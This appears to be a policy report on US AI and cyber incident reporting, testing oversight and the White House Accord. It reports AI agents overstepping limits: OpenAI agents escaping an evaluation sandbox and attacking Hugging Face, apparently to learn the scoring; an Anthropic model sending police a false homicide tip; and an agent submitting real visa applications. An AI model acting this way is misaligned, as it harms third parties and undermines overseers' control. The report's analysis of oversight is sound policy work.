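### Which models crossed the line

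Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The usual estimate of training operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter needs about two operations to produce an output, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

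Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta would not have had to report this model. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

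The threshold could miss capable models. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Even an American company could have trained such a model without reporting it.

### The proposed quarterly rule

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to start within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

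A company that decided in November to start a large training run in March would have notified the bureau by mid-January and probably answered the first questions before training began. Officials would have had time to plan tests, but the rule would not have let them delay the training or the release.

Critics, including Republican members of Congress and free-market groups, argued that Biden was stretching a law about supplying the military to supervise a mostly civilian technology. They could also cite the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

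The government had a reasonable answer, because section 705 is broad, the rule would only have collected information, and a model that can break into networks is plainly relevant to national defense. But the argument was stronger for a single survey of the industry than for quarterly reports with no end date, which look more like ongoing regulation. The revocation left the rule unfinished before any court had settled the question, and developers have had no equivalent federal duty since. A later president could try section 705 again, but would face the same objections.

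### The incident reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Until then, the government had mostly relied on companies to volunteer information. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. Covered organizations will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

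Suppose ransomware locks a large hospital's records at noon on Monday, and by 6 p.m. its staff reasonably believe they are under attack. The hospital has until 6 p.m. on Thursday to report the incident. If it pays the attackers at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, it must report the payment by 10 a.m. on Thursday.

Under the law, nobody can sue a company over the report itself, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they got only from the report. CISA can't fine a company for failing to report, but it can ask the company for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Justice Department to go to court.

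Congress left it to CISA to decide which organizations and incidents the law covers. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to its breadth, cost and overlap with other rules. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that CISA based its categories partly on old sector plans, many from 2015, that weren't written to define whom to regulate.

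CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final CIRCIA rule, and then its own target of September 2026. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security caused some of the delay. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed.

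In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* noted in November. CISA had just released a more detailed form that records attackers' methods in standard terms, so that staff can spot connections between reports. Those outside the federal civilian agencies can use the form voluntarily.

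### Fifty-two overlapping requirements

CIRCIA also created a council of federal agencies to sort out the overlap between reporting rules. In September 2023 the council reported that it had found 52 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents. Of these, 45 were in force, under 22 different agencies, and seven were proposals. Some of the main ones show how much they differ:

| Who must report | Time limit | Who receives the report |
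|---|---|---|
| Banks | 36 hours after deciding that a serious incident has occurred | Their banking regulator |
| Defense contractors | 72 hours after discovery | The Defense Department |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the public |
| Health care providers, for breaches affecting 500 or more people | 60 days after discovery | The Department of Health and Human Services, patients and the media |
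| Organizations covered by CIRCIA, once the rule takes effect | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | CISA |

A publicly traded defense contractor that runs a power plant could have to report the same attack three times, with each deadline counted from a different starting point.

The council recommended a standard definition of a reportable incident, a 72-hour reporting deadline and a common form, and suggested that agencies look into a single website for reports. This gave agencies a shared list of the conflicts and a model to copy, but the council could not make any of them change a rule. The SEC, which is independent of the White House, had adopted its four-day requirement in July 2023, while the council was still working.

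Three years later the problem was still delaying CISA's own rule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable, but only if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement to share reports.

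### Whether the law would cover the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August.

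CIRCIA's reporting rule wasn't in force, so neither company had to report the breach under it. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, the two companies would have been in very different positions.

Hugging Face would probably have had to report under CISA's proposed rule, which covers information technology companies above the federal size limit for small businesses, and some smaller ones. The agents got in without permission, and the proposed exception for good-faith security testing applies only when the system's owner has asked for the test, which Hugging Face hadn't. The main doubt is whether the damage was "substantial". Under CISA's test, that depends on factors such as serious loss of confidentiality or disruption of the business.

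OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because the duty falls on the organization that experiences an incident and OpenAI's agents caused this one. A regulator might reply that the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own test environment. But OpenAI was entitled to run its software on its own machines, and the agents may have done no substantial damage there.

Under the proposed rule, CISA would have heard from the attacked company, which didn't know who was attacking it, but might not have heard from the company that found out. CISA could fix this by extending the reporting duty to organizations whose systems cause an incident elsewhere, although Congress might have to change the law first. The final rule could differ from the proposal, and its text was not public in November.

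Even a reporting duty on developers wouldn't help much if they don't notice what their agents are doing. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar. It told the police in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline that starts when a company believes an incident has occurred would not have shortened those 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, but without knowing when the company found out, it is hard to say how much of that delay a deadline could have prevented.

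California has required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit from January 2027.

### Reporting what an agent did by itself

Cyber reporting rules also leave out incidents in which no computer is broken into. During tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one agent was supposed to fill in a practice form but used the real one when the practice form wouldn't load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

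The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. National Law Review lists some of the agencies' examples, including contacting outsiders, making payments and moving physical machinery without authorization. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

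According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report to CISA and can voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. These practices cover much more than CIRCIA does, but the additional reporting is voluntary.

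Near-miss reports would be especially useful to testers. A company whose agent found a way out of its test environment might dismiss the case as a fluke, but if five developers reported the same way out, CAISI could build a test for it before an agent did any damage.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has proposed

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, has the job of reviewing how the government receives reports of AI-related hacks, breaches and other incidents. It is also supposed to recommend better responses using powers agencies already have, according to the charter described in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. STL.News (2026) noted that the Force has no known enforcement powers.

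The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force began by warning companies, after the visa applications became public, that they must disclose incidents immediately and that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the defense under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, to build a reporting system. It did not discuss new laws or rules. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, whose subjects include "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

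Two days later Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He said a developer cannot blame the agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported the remarks.

By November the Force was offering incentives instead. Michael told its 12 November meeting that he was making progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to make companies more willing to report. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, attributes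 this to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg.

The warning and the offer are compatible if the government is lenient with companies that report promptly and punishes those that hide problems. Aviation works somewhat like this. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run program within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. But pilots know the terms in advance, whereas the Force had not published any for AI developers.

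Developers have good reason to want legal protections for their reports. Hoefer noted that a candid report shows what failed and when engineers knew about it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. Agencies can promise to hold back their own enforcement, but they can't stop a company like Hugging Face from suing. CIRCIA's protections apply to reports made to CISA, so a report to CAISI about an agent that merely escaped its instructions may not qualify. The 2015 information-sharing law might protect some of the technical details. CNA reported that the law was in force in November but due to expire in December.

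No federal duty to report AI incidents had followed by early December. On 3 December, the White House and six developers agreed on milestones for auditors and internal controls. CNA lists no commitment to report incidents among them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A report made within 72 hours rarely explains why an incident happened. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate the causes of major incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its first 15 members served part-time. Some were officials from agencies such as NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Justice Department, and others came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Verizon.

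The board published three reports:

| Report | Incident | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs | Vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer; nobody had a full picture of how often attackers had used the flaw |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies | Simple tricks worked, such as taking over a victim's phone number; companies should stop relying on login codes sent by text message |
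| April 2024 | Chinese hackers' theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud | The intrusion was preventable; Microsoft's security culture was inadequate |

The Microsoft report was by far the most critical. Hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email from 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion because it paid for extra activity logs that many other customers didn't have.

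The board's report carried no penalty and could not force Microsoft to change, but the company did respond. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee for the problems the board found. Microsoft had started a security program before the report came out, so the changes were not all due to the board.

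The board couldn't issue subpoenas, and the Biden administration asked Congress to give it that power but didn't succeed. Microsoft cooperated anyway, as most companies probably would when the government is a big customer, but its cooperation had limits. It had published a theory of how the hackers got the key and later realized that it had no evidence for an important part of it. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A subpoena wouldn't have answered the central question of how the key was stolen, because Microsoft didn't know.

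Conflicts of interest were harder to deal with. The industry members understood how large networks fail because they worked at companies that ran them, but those companies competed with the ones under review. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, recused herself from the Microsoft review. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, though he had left it years earlier. The officials on the board had conflicts too, since they might have to criticize their own agencies. Biden had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, an attack in which the government's defenses had failed, but it reviewed Log4j first and never published a report on SolarWinds.

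On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, to end what he called the misuse of resources. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies, and never finished the review.

Congress had not written the board into law, so a short memorandum was enough to remove all its members. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is much better protected. Congress established it by statute, gave it subpoena power and set five-year terms for its members. Its reports also can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines less reason to withhold information from investigators.

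### Who can investigate an AI incident now

No federal body has the specific job of explaining why an AI agent broke into someone else's network. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published its own account, as did two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. A 72-hour report would not have contained this useful information. But outside researchers presumably need a developer's permission to see its records, and the next developer may refuse.

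Law enforcement agencies can demand records. The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer questions about possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the Justice Department can use grand juries in criminal cases. In November 2026, the department announced an AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

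These investigators look for violations of the law, and an agent's unprompted attack may not involve one. The White House's June 2026 order made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors but didn't change what they must prove. The main federal hacking statute generally requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, and a developer whose agent ignored its instructions may not have intended any access. Engineers at other companies would still need to know how the agent got out.

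## White House control, company commitments and the independence of testing

David Sacks stepped down as White House AI czar in March 2026, and nobody had replaced him by July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In the autumn, President Trump created a task force under his intelligence chief to coordinate the agencies' work on AI, and six companies promised him they would set up controls and hire outside auditors. By then, CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments of models.

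### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its four leaders all have other jobs, and any power they have over companies or agencies comes from those jobs.

| Leader | Main job | Role in the Force | What the main job lets them do |
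|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Co-leads the group on the White House Accord | Exclude suppliers from intelligence agencies' purchases |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility | Investigate unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Reporting and response | Advise the Defense Secretary on AI suppliers, as he did on Anthropic |
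| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | Set federal hiring rules |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports the committee assignments. Kupor's assignment is surprising because critical infrastructure is CISA's specialty and his own office manages the federal workforce.

Citing the Wall Street Journal, Riley (2026) reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force. The published lists, which may be incomplete, don't include NSA's director or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs both CAISSI and export controls. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that the Force has to reconcile bitterly opposed groups within the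 Cabinet, and a department without a seat will find it harder to make its case.

The White House does not appear to have published an executive order creating the Force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that Trump's post did not explain what authority it would have. Gold reported on 15 October that the Force had adopted a charter, and the White House said after that day's meeting that it had formally set up the group for 120 days. A group created this way gets no new power over companies, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

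Two people from outside the government also take part: Sacks, who is to lead a study of AI risks, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Under a 1972 law, groups that advise the president must generally open their meetings and records to the public, unless all their members are federal officials. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a group can keep this exemption when outsiders participate, as long as they have no vote or veto. If Sacks and Rice have no vote or veto, the Force can probably meet in private.

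The Force must report to Trump by about 12 February 2027, counting from its first meeting. The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter then allows the Force's work to continue or move to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Clayton has already rejected a coordinated slowdown in AI development and pointed instead to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

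Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. She is right that the Force may not last. It has no more legal protection than the Cyber Safety Review Board had, and the administration dismissed that board's members with just a short memorandum.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Blanche said it would help his department work with Clayton. The task force's stated targets are foreign governments and the hackers they sponsor, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud, which might include a developer that lied to customers about its safeguards.

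### What the six companies promised

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It describes four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) details in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when White House officials met the companies and announced several, which CNA reported from the White House's statement.

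| Layer | What each company promised | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
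| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This order isn't necessarily a mistake, because an auditor can use that month to learn how a company works. CNA listed no date for finishing an audit or publishing its results.

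The auditor's job under the Accord is also fairly narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company designs its monitoring software to check one in every hundred network connections that its agents make, the auditor could confirm that the software does this and give the company a clean report, even though nobody checks the other 99. An auditor could also object that the design is too weak, but the Accord doesn't clearly require auditors to do so.

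The independence of the testing depends heavily on the standards, which the companies are writing themselves. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. For encryption products, the government writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and reviews their reports, but the Accord gives it none of these roles.

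Joint standards would at least make one company's audit comparable with another's. They could also create legal trouble, because competitors that meet to agree on rules can restrict competition. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) pointed out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. The law firm also likened the Accord's use of auditors to new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. California could therefore check the auditors' qualifications before the federal government does.

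Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI that lets the government examine its models, but it has not joined the other companies' promise about audits.

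### Who checks whether the companies comply

Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead the Force's working group on implementing the Accord. Clayton said after the first meeting that the Force had set out a path to ensure that the companies implement the Accord. On 8 November, however, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Under the December statement, each company's own board committee reviews its compliance. The working group can ask a company for an audit report, but the Accord does not require the company to provide it.

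The Accord isn't legally enforceable, but the FTC may have some power over companies that sign it. The FTC has long treated a company's false claims about its own privacy or security practices as deceptive. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls and no auditor had, the FTC could bring a case without any new AI law. It would be much harder to bring a case against a company that had hired a lenient auditor and described the results accurately.

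CAISSI could provide a better check. Four of the six signatories (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) already have testing agreements with it. If an auditor reported that a company's controls reliably kept its agents inside a test environment, CAISSI's testers could try to get an agent out. No published account of the Accord gives CAISSI this role, and the center would need more people and money to take it on.

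### The testing center in late 2026

CAISSI is the center's second new name in about 16 months. It follows from the order on terminology that Trump signed on the same day as the Accord, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The renaming didn't change what the center tests.

The changes in the center's leadership have probably done more harm. Collin Burns became director in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, PYMNTS reported, citing The Hill. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic the month before. Burns's ties were a reasonable concern because the center tests Anthropic's models, but officials could have kept him out of those tests. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, although The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was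 always temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also run the center.

The center has $10 million for fiscal year 2026, while the British institute has roughly $80 million, based on the ratio reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The American center has closer access to most of the leading developers, which are American companies, but much less money to use that access. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

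The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. White House officials instructed the center in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, but it still publishes guidance. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Officials had wanted the halt while they put the June order into effect, but by August they had reportedly finished the order's testing framework, which weakened that reason.

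### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the article did not name the office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. This is weak evidence that supervision of the center has changed, but it is consistent with the White House's reported order to stop publishing.

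The center is independent of the companies it tests but has never been legally independent of the president, although the Associated Press described it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It is part of NIST, which is part of Commerce, and the president can fire the commerce secretary. The center relied mostly on custom to protect its findings, since NIST has a long reputation as a technical agency that stays out of politics. An informal reporting line can weaken that custom without a rule change.

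Supporters of a closer relationship with the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved. A small office inside NIST is easy to leave out, and it has no power over other agencies. If its testers found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, a White House official could get all the relevant agencies on the phone overnight, even on a weekend.

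The reporting arrangement has had few visible benefits so far. Congress decides the center's budget, and no increase is on record since the arrangement began. The White House could also get urgent results quickly without supervising the people who produce them, by requiring the center to send each serious finding to the National Security Council staff and the developer at the same time.

Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. The White House has promoted the Accord and rejected new regulation, so a report that a signatory's safeguards had failed would embarrass it. Officials might also be tempted to publicize bad results about a company they dislike. Anthropic, which has sued the administration and signed its Accord, could reasonably worry about who sees its test results and how they use them.

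There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but altering one would be easy to hide. Suppose the center found that a model completed a simulated attack in four of ten attempts, and an official asked for more tests before the result went to other agencies. The request could be sensible, because ten attempts are few, or it could be a way to delay bad news until after the model's launch. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the assessments are unpublished and the agreements are confidential.

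The Associated Press compared the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars. That agency isn't independent of the president either, but it routinely publishes standardized ratings, and a 2005 law requires carmakers to print them on the window stickers of new cars. Buyers and journalists would notice if a popular car had no rating. CAISI couldn't publish everything it learns about an unreleased model, but it could publish a few standard scores for every major model once the public can use it, which would make a missing score just as noticeable.

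### The Accountability Office's test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has studied many groups like the Force, and in 2023 it published eight leading practices for agencies that work together. Five are especially useful here: agreeing on outcomes, having clear leadership, ensuring accountability, pooling resources and putting agreements in writing.

GAO wants agencies to define a common outcome so they can later tell whether they achieved it. Under the Force's charter, members are to plan for AI-related threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", in the words Riley quoted. Those aims can conflict, and the charter's published wording includes no measure of either. A better outcome might be that CISA learns of every serious test result within two days. The Force's one goal that anyone can check is its report to Trump, which is only a step toward safer models.

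Leadership is the Force's main strength. Clayton is clearly in charge and reports directly to the president. GAO also looks for lasting leadership, however, and the Force may not continue past its 120 days. Leadership is weaker at the lower levels, because the person running CAISSI has another full-time job and Cairncross must carry out his part of the June order while sharing responsibility for the Accord with Clayton.

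The arrangement is weak on accountability. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, each company's board reviews its own company, and nobody has announced regular public reports on the Force or the board reviews. Congress can still hold hearings and ask GAO for an audit. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force plans to consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and others. These groups may give useful advice, but they can't hold the Force to account without information about what it does.

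The White House has not announced any money for the Force, whose members presumably use their own agencies' staff. Those staff may be enough to write a report, but not to test models or check audits. Kupor could help the center more cheaply than anyone else on the Force, because his office can make it easier for agencies to hire specialists. There is no published account of any plan by him to do so.

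Many written agreements exist, but most are not public. The public knows the Force's charter mainly from press reports, and the August framework for testing covered models is still unpublished. The Accord is public and about a page long. The most serious gap concerns CAISSI's relationship with the White House. If the reporting line is informal, as the two former officials said, a tester who receives an improper request may have no document setting out who can give orders or how to object.

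GAO designed these practices to help agencies cooperate, but cooperation doesn't guarantee honest findings. The Force could get a permanent leader, a budget and a detailed charter and still pressure the center's testers. Clearer White House leadership could even make such pressure easier to apply. Protecting the findings would require separate rules on who can change or withhold them, and those rules would be more durable in a statute.

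### What a law could settle

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. Trump's order on terminology would not override a name set by statute.

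Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many critical technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Even the full $20 million would be about a quarter of the British budget. An authorization only sets an amount that Congress may provide, so the center would still depend on a separate spending decision every year.

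It is unclear whether the full House has taken up the bill since June. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Engadget reported that Democrats won majorities in the November elections, so the committees will probably have new leaders. That may not hurt the bill much, since members of both parties voted for it.

Congress could also write the center into law as part of a broader bill. Obernolte and Trahan were working on a draft that combines it with safety provisions for frontier models and would override many state AI laws. Such a bill could give the center more duties, but the fight over state laws could delay its passage. Crowell & Moring described another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which resembles the Accord in calling for internal risk management and independent evaluation. If Congress made those duties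 compulsory, someone would have to enforce them, and the center would be an obvious source of technical help.

Writing the center into law would stop a president from abolishing it with a memorandum. By itself, that would not give the testers access to a model if its developer refused, protect the director from dismissal or require the center to publish anything. Roll Call's account of Obernolte's bill mentions none of these measures. Congress would also have to decide whether White House officials may see a finding before publication and whether they may ask for changes.

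Congress solved a similar problem with a 1977 law that lets the head of the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, publish technical reports without any other official approving their content. The president can still fire the agency's head, but the White House has no right to edit the figures. A similar law for CAISI could let the center withhold details that would help an attacker, provided it gave them to the congressional intelligence committees.

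Such a rule would probably protect findings better than a fixed term for the director. The law sets a four-year term for the commissioner of labor statistics, but Trump fired the commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau still published the next month's figures on schedule, and they were also weak.
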